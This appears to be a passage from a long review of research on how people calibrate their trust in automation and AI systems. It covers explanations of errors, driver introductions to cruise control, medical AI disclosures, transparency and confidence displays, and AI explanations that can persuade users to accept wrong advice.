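Explaining why a system makes mistakes seems a natural way to teach users its limits. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran an influential early test of this in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier.

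At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted", so it reduced the disuse of good aids but also encouraged the misuse of poor ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in bias towards following the aid, with no sign of better discrimination.

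Even a true explanation could have this effect. Suppose students learn that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier. If it then reports a soldier on an empty hillside, they may dismiss the mistake as a known quirk, whereas students who hadn't been told might wonder what else it gets wrong. People often expect automation to be nearly perfect, so a mistake shocks them unless they have been told to expect it. They may also feel that designers who understand their aid's faults have them under control.

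Explaining to a student why the aid was wrong does not make the aid more accurate. If it was wrong on 12 of the last 40 slides, it was still right 70 per cent of the time. The explanation justifies more trust only if the student can use it to tell good advice from bad.

Suppose 15 of the 40 slides had strong shadows and 10 of the 12 mistakes were on those slides. A student who can recognise the shadows has good reason to follow the aid on the other 25 slides, where it was right 23 times, and to ignore it on the shadowy ones, where it was right only 5 times. If the slides appear too briefly for the student to notice the shadows, the explanation gives no reason to trust the aid more than before. An explanation of errors should therefore include how often the cause arises and how to recognise it.

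### What drivers learn from a description

Driving experiments have tested what happens when an introduction leaves out a system's limits or exaggerates them. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes a simulator study of adaptive cruise control with 51 drivers, selected from 396 applicants and divided into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system, another read one that left out its potential problems, and the third read one that added problems that never occurred.

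All the drivers then used an identical system on the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times within six weeks. While driving, they worked on a visual task. Beggiato used their completion rate as a measure of situation awareness, since a driver who expects trouble should look away from the road less. The groups differed in both trust and attention.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention in critical situations |
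|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers did less of the visual task as a possible problem approached |
| Left out real problems | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did less of the task only after they had met the problem once |
| Added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers became less watchful for the imaginary problems by the second drive |

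In this study, drivers' knowledge changed, and so did something close to discrimination. The correctly informed drivers kept working on the visual task when the system could cope and cut back when it might not, rather than simply becoming more cautious. Drivers given the idealised description learned to do the same only after the system had failed on them. Such a failure is harmless in a simulator but could cause a crash on a real motorway.

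The trust results are harder to interpret. With experience, the mental models in all three groups moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Yet trust kept falling among the drivers who had read the idealised description, while it rose in the other groups. All the drivers used the same system, so a correct mental model was evidently not enough to make their trust converge. The drivers whose description had left out the problems may have felt let down, which would fit Lee and See's view that trust is partly a feeling about whether a system meets expectations. We cannot tell from the ratings which group's trust best matched the system's actual performance.

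Beggiato concludes that, in the long run, the more information drivers receive about potential problems the better, because unnecessary warnings lowered trust only at the start. But those warnings also stopped affecting drivers' attention by the second drive. A driver who has learned that some warnings are false can't tell a limit that doesn't exist from a real one that seldom arises. Even correct knowledge tends to fade if nothing on the road confirms it. A long list of limits could therefore make drivers less likely to heed the few that matter most.

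Lists can also leave out important limits. Klingegård notes that carmakers typically tell drivers that steering assistance can be affected by unclear or damaged lane markings, blocked sensors and extreme temperatures. They rarely mention bad weather or bright light, and the limits they list vary greatly between manufacturers. A driver facing low sun may not connect it with anything in the manual.

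### What prior warning does when a system malfunctions

A system can also malfunction in conditions it normally handles. Two simulator experiments published in 2019 tested whether warning drivers in advance protects their trust when this happens. The drivers played a game while the car drove itself on a motorway and overtook other vehicles, and they repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 31 people, a malfunction halfway through the drive lowered average trust from 5.69 to 5.06. After one more successful overtaking manoeuvre, it was back to 5.74.

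The second experiment, with 47 people, varied what drivers knew beforehand. About half learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and that the car would then enter an emergency safe mode. They also experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The other drivers learned only that the car had a safe mode. Among those who later had a malfunction, average trust fell by 0.47 points in the uninformed group and by 0.08 in the informed group. Learning about the weakness had not significantly lowered trust at the start of the main drive.

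The two groups in this comparison had only 11 and 12 members. The researchers also tested the drop in trust in each group separately, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two drops directly. By the end of the drive, both groups rated their trust at about 5.9, so any protection was brief. The informed drivers had both read about the malfunction and experienced one, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

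The informed group expected a malfunction more than the uninformed group, so the information did change what drivers knew. It also seems to have made their trust steadier, but steady trust is not necessarily calibrated. A malfunction is new evidence to a driver who did not know it could happen, so trusting the car less for a while may be reasonable. An informed driver learns less from the malfunction and has less reason to change their mind. The experiment did not measure whether drivers watched the road more closely when a white lorry came into view, so it cannot show whether the information helped them tell when the car might fail.

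Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that users' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. If this holds more widely, teaching people a system's limits could make them safer without changing their trust scores, and a researcher who measured only trust would conclude that the teaching had failed.

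### Disclosing the limits of a medical AI

Drivers in the cruise control study could eventually see when the system had failed, but users of a diagnostic AI often can't, because they don't know the right diagnosis. Ventura and colleagues tested introductions to such a system with 418 people broadly representative of the UK population by age, sex and region. The AI scored photographs of skin lesions for how likely each lesion was to be melanoma, a serious skin cancer. It also displayed a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced its answer.

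Ventura and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions:

- **Low information:** no examples.
- **Positive examples:** two predictions in which the AI was confident.
- **Negative examples:** two predictions in which the AI was unconfident.
- **Full disclosure:** one confident and one unconfident prediction.
- **Limitations:** the full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the prediction, although the lesion was the same.

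Each participant then saw one of five sets of 15 cases. For every case, they rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers combined the two ratings into one measure of trust. The 10 per cent of participants with the best accuracy estimates could earn a bonus, which rewarded careful judgement without favouring high or low trust.

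As in the study of camouflaged soldiers, people who were told about a weakness of the AI, in this case that a slight blur can change its diagnosis, trusted it more. Average trust across the cases was about 73 out of 100 in the limitations group and 67 in the low-information group, and estimates of accuracy were higher by about the same amount. The groups did not differ on a general trust questionnaire after the task, once the researchers had allowed for participants' prior attitudes.

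The effect may not come from the demonstration of limits alone, because the limitations group had also seen two examples, which the low-information group had not. The limitations group's trust did not differ significantly from that of the full-disclosure group, which saw the same kinds of example but no demonstration of limits. Positive and negative examples had similar effects, so the AI's behavior in the introduction seems to have mattered little.

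It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. The researchers compared participants' trust with six measures of the AI's performance, including its accuracy and its recall, which is the share of actual melanomas it identified. The limitations and low-information groups differed significantly in calibration on only three of the six. In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions participants had seen, so neither 67 nor 73 was clearly the better level of trust. Participants also did not have to act on any prediction. The main analysis averaged each person's trust over the 15 cases, so it cannot show whether they trusted right predictions more than wrong ones.

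Averaged over the six measures, the set of cases a participant saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in prediction quality and that experience matters more than what people are told beforehand.

Another possible explanation is that the set of cases affected calibration without participants noticing how often the AI was right. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, participants whose AI was right in 70 per cent of cases would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right in 50 per cent would be 20 points out. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration. The variation in trust itself is a better guide to what participants noticed. The set of cases explained about 6 per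 cent of that variation and the introduction added about 5 per cent, so the two had similar effects on trust.

Calibration did not improve as participants worked through the cases. This is unsurprising, because participants could see when the AI was confident or when its scores disagreed, but only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

### Practice with feedback

Outcome feedback, or learning the right answer after each case, gives users evidence that a written introduction cannot. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for its effects in 74 earlier studies of people working with AI, comparing how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. The typical study had one session and no practice trials, and only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback in any condition.

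Without feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly worse than the better of the two alone, and with feedback slightly better, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, and with both it scored 0.30 above, though the range of plausible values for the 0.30 included zero. Berger, Burton and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn to check them against results.

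This is only a correlation, since none of the studies varied whether people received feedback. Those that provided it may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants, although adjusting for other features one at a time did not change the direction of the result. The studies also measured joint performance, not discrimination. In three studies with trial-level data, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when the task gave them informative signals. Fading is such a signal for the form-reading program.

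Telling people about an AI's specific weaknesses can also help in tasks where they have to keep acting as conditions change. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found this for operators with AI support in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. Better performance is more useful evidence than a rise in trust would be, because it shows how well people and the AI did the job, but it is not proof that people got better at telling the AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

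### Rules for when to override

A designer may not know in which cases users rely on a system wrongly. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a way to find these cases automatically and build a lesson, which they called onboarding, around them. In an early version, people studied examples chosen by an algorithm and worked out their own rules for when to rely on the AI. A 2023 version supplied the rules as well:

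1. A program compares people's past decisions with the AI's results and finds groups of similar cases in which people trusted the AI too much or too little.
2. A language model describes each group in words, such as "highways at night".
3. The description becomes a rule, such as ignoring the AI for pictures of highways at night.
4. New users practise on examples from each group and receive feedback along with the rule.

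This training improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when they had to spot traffic lights in poor-quality images. Participants who received recommendations about when to rely on the AI, but no training, did worse than those who received neither. The training helped less on a question-answering task, possibly because the AI's explanations already gave people some idea of when to believe it. The method directly teaches people to tell when to rely on the AI, and its mixed results suggest that a correct rule may be of little use to people who have not practised applying it.

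Later work had people look for the faults themselves. Bharos (2022), in *To Err Is AI!*, proposed training users to rely on an AI appropriately by having them debug it, examining how it reaches its answers and where it goes wrong. A 2024 paper on the same idea reported that the exercise did not make reliance more appropriate. People relied on the AI less afterwards, perhaps because they had seen its weaknesses so early. With the camouflaged soldiers, by contrast, information about errors raised trust. In both cases, information about weaknesses changed how much people relied on the system but did not help them decide when to rely on it.

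### General education about AI

Many people use several systems, and teaching them about each one separately takes time. An alternative is to teach AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit goal of machine learning lessons.

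In one example, pupils sort cards of animals by their features, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree, and then write the rules as a computer program. At each stage they use a ready-made version, then modify it, then create their own. A class that builds its tree around the question "Can it fly?" might find that the program does not classify a penguin as a bird. The pupils would then know why it failed and could predict that it would also fail on an ostrich.

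Few existing lessons go this far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, which found that almost 60 per cent of the entries on supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, involved only the most superficial contact. Pupils used a model without seeing it, pressed buttons or used a finished model. Only two entries asked pupils to create something freely.

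The argument for AI literacy is plausible, but Haritz and colleagues offer a teaching framework and do not test whether it improves trust. The research they cite mostly concerns how much people trust AI systems. AI literacy tends to reduce trust in systems whose workings people cannot see, while recognising a system's practical value tends to increase reliance. Neither effect shows that people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

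The skin-lesion study provides a little direct evidence. People who scored higher on a short test of AI knowledge did not consistently trust the AI more or less than others, and their trust was not consistently better calibrated. However, the test was so unreliable that it could easily have missed a real connection. General knowledge probably has a limited effect anyway, because someone may know that AI systems fail on cases unlike their training data without knowing which photographs of skin are unusual for a particular system.

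### Building a lesson around recognisable failures

The most promising lessons combine a specific failure condition, a sign of it that users can recognise, and practice in responding to that sign. For cruise control, "the radar filters out stationary returns" is true but doesn't help someone who is driving. It would be better to teach drivers that the system may not respond when the car in front changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle, because they can see that happen.

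Drivers can practice on the same pairs of cases that reveal what users believe. They predict whether the system will brake in each scene, then see what it does. Predicting first exposes false beliefs that drivers might otherwise not notice, because a driver who only watches both scenes may feel that they knew the answer all along.

A practice session has to include far more failures than normal use, which may lead people to expect failure everywhere, as may have happened to the people who debugged an AI. In the face-matching experiment, the proportion of mismatched pairs affected people's bias, so the mix of cases in training probably does too. Trainers can tell users how often the failure really occurs and end with a session in which it occurs about that often. They can also include cases that look risky but the system handles well, so that users learn when they can leave it alone.

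Training cannot teach people to recognise a failure that gives no sign in advance. A driver may know that the radar can stop detecting the car ahead on a bend, but cannot tell when this happens. Unless the car displays that it no longer detects the vehicle ahead, the driver must either be wary on every bend or switch the system off.

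## Showing the system's state and confidence during use

Even a correct mental model does not include facts that change from second to second, such as whether cruise control has just lost track of the car ahead. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have needed to see which mode their receiver was in even if they had fully understood dead reckoning.

Display transparency means showing in real time what a system is doing, why, how sure it is and what it will do next. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on people working with AI in military operations, distinguishes it from explainability, which gives the reasons for an output, usually afterwards. The report argues that people under time pressure depend mainly on the display, while explanations mostly improve the mental model they bring to the next situation. It also argues that users' mental models of AI systems that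 learn will always have gaps, and says displays should make up for them.

Some researchers doubt that users can read such displays when it matters. The committee notes their view that people in demanding military work have no attention to spare for judging an AI's performance, and should learn about it in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. Experiments can test this by measuring whether a display helps people tell right advice from wrong, and how much effort that takes.

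### Three levels of information about a system

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what such a display should contain. They wrote it for agents, meaning systems that plan or act with some independence, but it also fits simpler automation. It has three levels, shown here with the messages a car might display when its cruise control loses the vehicle ahead on a bend:

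- **Level 1, goals and actions:** what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it proposes to do. "Speeding up from 90 to the set speed of 110."
- **Level 2, reasoning:** why it is doing this, and which constraints it has taken into account. "No vehicle detected ahead."
- **Level 3, projections and uncertainty:** what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how sure it is. "Will reach 110 in six seconds. Detection unreliable on this bend."

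Chen and colleagues based their levels on Endsley's, but theirs describe what a display provides about one agent, whereas Endsley's describe what a person knows about the whole situation. A driver who has only read Chen's Level 3 message has perceived it, which is Endsley's Level 1. The driver reaches Endsley's Level 3 by working out that the car will close in on the vehicle it has lost track of.

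Endsley's levels build on one another, since people usually project from what they have understood. Chen and colleagues hold that a display need not include all three levels of their own model. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning behind it.

Chen and colleagues sort the possible results by whether the agent is right and what the operator does. Besides proper use, misuse and disuse, they include cases where the operator rightly rejects the agent's plan but replaces it with another bad one, which cannot happen in a yes/no task. A good display should lead operators to accept correct advice and override wrong advice more often. It need not make people trust the agent more: "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If the agent is unreliable, a good display should lower trust.

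The researchers expected more information to mean more work for the operator. Designers can offset some of this extra work by having the system calculate projections or by replacing text with graphics. For example, the size of a vehicle's icon could show how soon the vehicle will reach its target, and the icon's opacity could show how well equipped the vehicle is for the task.

### Testing the three levels

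*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle from a computer. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions: one block with Level 1 information only, one with Levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. In each block, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

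The National Academies committee quotes the results separately for right and wrong recommendations:

| Information added | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Level 2) | Up 11% | Up 12% |
| Uncertainty (Level 3) | Up a further 2% | Up a further 14% |

The rates in both columns rose. A change in bias alone would have raised one and lowered the other, so participants must have become better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. If the figures are percentage points, this discrimination rose by 23 points when the system showed its reasoning and by another 16 when it also showed its uncertainty. Almost all of the second gain came from participants rejecting wrong advice more often.

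Participants' trust ratings also rose with transparency, but this is weak evidence of better calibration. The agent was right five times out of eight with every display, so higher ratings were an improvement only if participants had trusted it too little with the less transparent displays. It may be reasonable to trust an agent more when its display makes its mistakes easier to catch, but the ratings don't show whether participants trusted it more for that reason or because the display impressed them.

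Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time, but their task may have favoured transparency. The agent's mistakes came from facts that its plan did not include, so participants who knew those facts and could see the agent's reasoning had a fair chance of noticing the omission. Displaying the reasoning would help less when users have no independent way to spot a mistake. The agent was also wrong three times in eight, which gives people more reason to look for errors than most systems used at work do.

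### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

A system's capability can change during a single task. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people have to keep recalibrating their reliance as that capability changes. A continuously updated confidence display is meant to help them do this.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of an aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Pilots need to know where the ice is because stalls caused by ice on the wings and on the tail call for roughly opposite responses. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also had a display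 of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time, which Taylor describes as a trend display in a presentation on trust calibration.

The pilots with the trend display had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the other group. This is direct evidence that their beliefs moved closer to the aid's capability and did not merely rise. Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the advantage came from having it case by case.

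A display can improve knowledge without improving what people do. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 use a simulated car that steered itself and kept its distance. Over three weeks the drivers encountered sharp bends, worn road markings, traffic jams and fog, any of which could make the automation stop. One group had a basic visual display, and the other had sounds, signals through the steering wheel, and an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits. On a bend, such an indicator can use the car's speed and the radius of the curve ahead to warn the driver before the automated steering stops.

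Drivers with the richer interface learned more about the automation and were more aware of which mode it was in, though the effects varied with the situation. They did not necessarily take over control any better. Their trust also rose. Monsaingeon and colleagues had predicted this increase, but not that trust would match the car's abilities more closely. The interface combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show which one taught drivers about the automation's limits.

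### What reviews of transparency have found

The benefits are less consistent across many experiments than in those of Mercado and McGuirl. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 review of 15 studies by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, who found significant support for using transparency to counter the loss of awareness that comes with leaving a task to automation. The committee also found that the studies tested displays of very different kinds of information, and that nobody yet knows which kinds are most valuable.

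Rajabiyazdi, of the University of Toronto, combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Other reviews have been more favourable, at least about how accurately people use the automation. These findings are compatible because a display can make people much better at recognising errors while hardly changing their scores. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, a user with a discrimination of 0.50 gave only one more correct answer than a user who followed all the advice. Averaging displays that help with displays that distract could also produce an effect near zero.

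The average may also combine users who respond differently. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more transparency helped people with good attention control use automation more accurately, but did not help people with poorer control. A designer who tests a display only on selected, highly trained operators could overestimate its value to everyone else.

Trust and performance do not always respond to the same information. For *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat (2022) ran an online experiment in which 180 people worked with an agent on an interactive task. Explaining what the agent was doing (Level 1) led to better performance, while explaining why (Level 2) raised trust, so choosing a display by trust scores would have missed the one that improved performance. In two Army studies described in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming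 Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose as the display became more transparent but stopped rising when it included uncertainty. This is plausible, since information about uncertainty gives people reasons to doubt the system as well as to trust it.

The evidence that these displays increase workload is weaker than one might expect. Five of the studies cited by the National Academies committee found no increase in perceived workload. Another, on automated driving, found an increase when the display included uncertainty, but drivers also took over better. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that making a ship collision-avoidance system more transparent affected situation awareness and performance but not mental workload. These workload measures were mostly self-ratings, and someone may miss an event on another screen without feeling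 busier.

### When the system is confident and wrong

All these displays depend on the system having some ability to detect when it might be wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested what happens when the system sometimes cannot do this. They recruited 272 people to judge whether individuals in US census data earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. Participants made 10 practice judgements and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they were right. Most participants received advice from an AI that was right in 32 of those 40 cases.

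Four groups received this advice. The first saw only the AI's answers, and the second also learned at the start that the AI was 80 per cent accurate. The third saw the AI's confidence in each answer. The fourth saw how often the AI had been right about similar people, a figure that came from a second program trained to find patterns in the AI's mistakes.

Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the figures would mislead participants in half of the AI's eight errors. In four errors, the confidence or accuracy figure was below the overall 80 per cent, which gave participants a reason to doubt the AI. In the other four, it was above 80 per cent.

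The table compares each group's odds of following advice with those of the group that saw only the answers. The odds are the number of times people followed the advice divided by the number of times they did not. A value of 2 means the odds were twice those of the answers-only group. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Type of advice | Told the AI was 80% accurate | Saw its confidence in each answer | Saw its accuracy for similar people |
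|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.32 | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 1.38* | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 1.31* | 2.79 | 1.88 |

People who saw a figure for each case were more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow flagged errors than people who saw no figure. But they were more likely to follow unflagged errors. The two effects on wrong advice roughly cancelled out, and neither group differed significantly from the answers-only group in how often they followed wrong advice overall. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong improved, but only because they followed more of the right advice.

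Suppose people followed 80 per cent of every type of advice when they saw only the answers. With the confidence figures as well, they would follow about 89 per cent of right advice, 71 per cent of flagged errors and 92 per cent of unflagged errors. They would follow about 81 per cent of wrong advice overall, so their discrimination would rise from 0 to about 0.08. If only one error in ten were unflagged and people responded in the same way, discrimination would rise to about 0.16. If nine in ten were unflagged, the gain would disappear.

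The people who learned only that the AI was 80 per cent accurate had higher odds of following every type of advice. The increase was about the same for each type but significant only for right advice. This looks like a change in bias, as expected from a figure that is the same in every case.

The gains in accuracy were small. People were right 78 per cent of the time without an AI, 79 per cent when they saw only its answers, 82.5 per cent with the confidence figures, and 81.5 per cent with the accuracy for similar people. Always following the AI would have given 80 per cent. Behzad and colleagues assigned people at random to four groups, but the group without an AI took part separately, so comparisons with it are weaker. The researchers suggest that the figures for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence figures, but the two groups did not differ significantly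 in how they treated either type of error.

Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, so these ratings alone would have shown neither the benefit nor the harm of the figures.

### Who decides when the automation takes over

The displays discussed so far inform people about advice they can accept or reject. Some automation also takes over tasks from its operator and hands them back. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied transparency in this kind of automation with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

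The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. The software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. The automation could take over a task when the estimate was too high and give one back when it was too low. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. The conditions varied in whether a panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change, and in whether the automation made the change itself or only suggested it and let the aviator decide. The simulation paused at intervals so the aviators could answer questions about the situation.

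| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Share of looking time on the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handoffs clearly improved comprehension. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and aviators who had made those decisions themselves would find it easier to answer. But knowing which tasks the automation is doing is an important part of situation awareness, as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* showed.

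Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced both comprehension and projection. Their averages support only the finding on comprehension, which fell mostly in the forced condition. Projection scores were much higher with the panel, and rated workload hardly changed. They based their conclusion about workload mainly on multitasking efficiency and performance with the warning lights. They reversed the signs of these scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, but with the signs restored, the aviators appear to have done better with the panel. Either the averages or the conclusion must be mislabelled, so the study is poor evidence that transparency overloads pilots.

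The trust questionnaire showed no significant differences between conditions. Aviators did spend less time watching the automated fuel task when handoffs were voluntary, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. But they had set the automation to perform equally well in every condition, at about 80 per cent on most tasks, so the experiment could not show whether aviators watched it less when it performed better. The panel also did not display how well the automation was performing, so it gave aviators little help in judging how closely to watch it.

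### Choosing what to display

A display should first show users the facts they cannot observe themselves and need in order to judge how much to rely on the system. For cruise control, the most important is whether the radar detects the vehicle ahead. Designers can use the list of decisions from a goal-directed task analysis to identify such facts. Showing the system's reasoning is most useful when users have information the system lacks, as in Mercado's experiment, because they can see what the reasoning leaves out.

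When a system should present information depends on what the information is for. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving pilots detailed information only on request or in quieter phases of flight. That suits explanations of the system's reasoning, but users won't ask about a problem unless they suspect one, and the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* did not. A system that loses an important ability should therefore report it without being asked. Another approach, which Taylor attributes to Okamura and Yamada, is to prompt users only when their trust clearly needs correcting. In their 2020 experiment, every kind of prompt improved calibration compared with none. This approach requires the system to infer from people's behaviour that they trust it too much or too little, and that inference can be wrong.

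The amount of information a system shows should depend on how much time users have and what else they are watching. A driver with two seconds to act needs to know what the car is about to do, and can learn the reason later. Designers can test whether each addition helps people accept more correct advice or reject more wrong advice, and leave out anything that does neither.

A display's effect also depends on whether it describes the situation or tells people what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had one that reported the state of the ice, and nine had one that issued commands. Accurate information of either kind helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially if the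 aid issued commands. A pilot can check a report of ice on the tail against how the aircraft is handling, but a command alone gives the pilot less to check.

Before displaying a system's confidence, designers should check it against results. When the system is 90 per cent confident, it should be right about 90 per cent of the time, and this should hold separately for each kind of case that users meet. Designers should also count the errors the system makes with high confidence, because the display will make people more likely to accept them. They should repeat the check whenever the system or its surroundings change.

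Users still need their mental model, because some errors will get past any check. Suppose the clerk with 80 clear and 20 faded forms has time to check 20, and the program displays its confidence in each form. If the program is least confident about the faded forms, the clerk can check the 20 forms with the lowest confidence and find about 10 of the 14 mistakes. If it is wrongly confident about half of the faded forms, the same method will lead the clerk to check 10 faded and 10 clear forms and find only 5 or 6 mistakes. A clerk who remembers that the program misreads faded ink can ignore the displayed confidence, check the faded forms and still find about 10.

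## Explaining the system's decisions

A clerk who knows that the form-reading program misreads faded ink can catch errors that its confidence display misses. An explanation of the program's output might teach the clerk about this weakness. The National Academies committee expects explanations, unlike displays, to help mainly with later decisions, because busy users have to put off reading a long explanation until a quieter period or a later review.

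Researchers can test this account by checking whether explanations that improve a user's mental model of a system also improve the user's decisions on new cases, including cases where the system is wrong.

### Teaching, checking and persuasion

Suppose the program reads an amount on a faded form as £170 and highlights the pen strokes it used. The real amount is £110, and one of the highlighted strokes is a crease in the paper. The highlighting could affect the clerk in different ways:

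- **Teaching:** After several such forms, the clerk notices that the program takes creases for ink when the real ink is faint, and looks out for this on later forms.
- **Checking:** The clerk sees that this stroke is a crease and corrects the amount, but learns nothing about the next form.
- **Persuasion:** The clerk takes the highlighting as a sign that the program has read the form carefully, and accepts £170.

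Only an explanation that teaches the clerk would improve decisions on new forms without highlighting. An explanation that helps the clerk check the advice improves discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, while the explanation is on the screen. An explanation that merely persuades changes only the clerk's bias, so the clerk follows more advice, both correct and incorrect.

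There are good reasons to expect explanations to persuade users. The committee notes that an explanation in professional jargon can earn trust whatever its content, because it sounds as if it came from an expert. Following the system's actual reasoning takes time and may be beyond the user. The committee also cites studies in which explanations created a risk of over-reliance even though they gave users no meaningful new information.

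### Explanations that make wrong advice more acceptable

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people make decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those experiments the AI was more accurate alone than when a person worked with it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Even an explanation with no useful content would have raised people's accuracy if it made them follow such an AI more often.

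Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

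On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

These totals combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 2 percentage points on those would cancel a loss of 10.5 points on the other eight. We would expect this pattern if the explanations persuaded people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Similarly, with the camouflaged soldiers, explaining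 an aid's errors raised trust even when the trust was unwarranted. Better-written explanations by a human expert brought no significant improvement over the AI's own.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes on their own. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

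### Making users think before they accept

People may have accepted wrong advice because they did not examine the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suspected in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people seldom do, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the photographs. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could notice an omission, such as rice, by comparing the list with the photograph.

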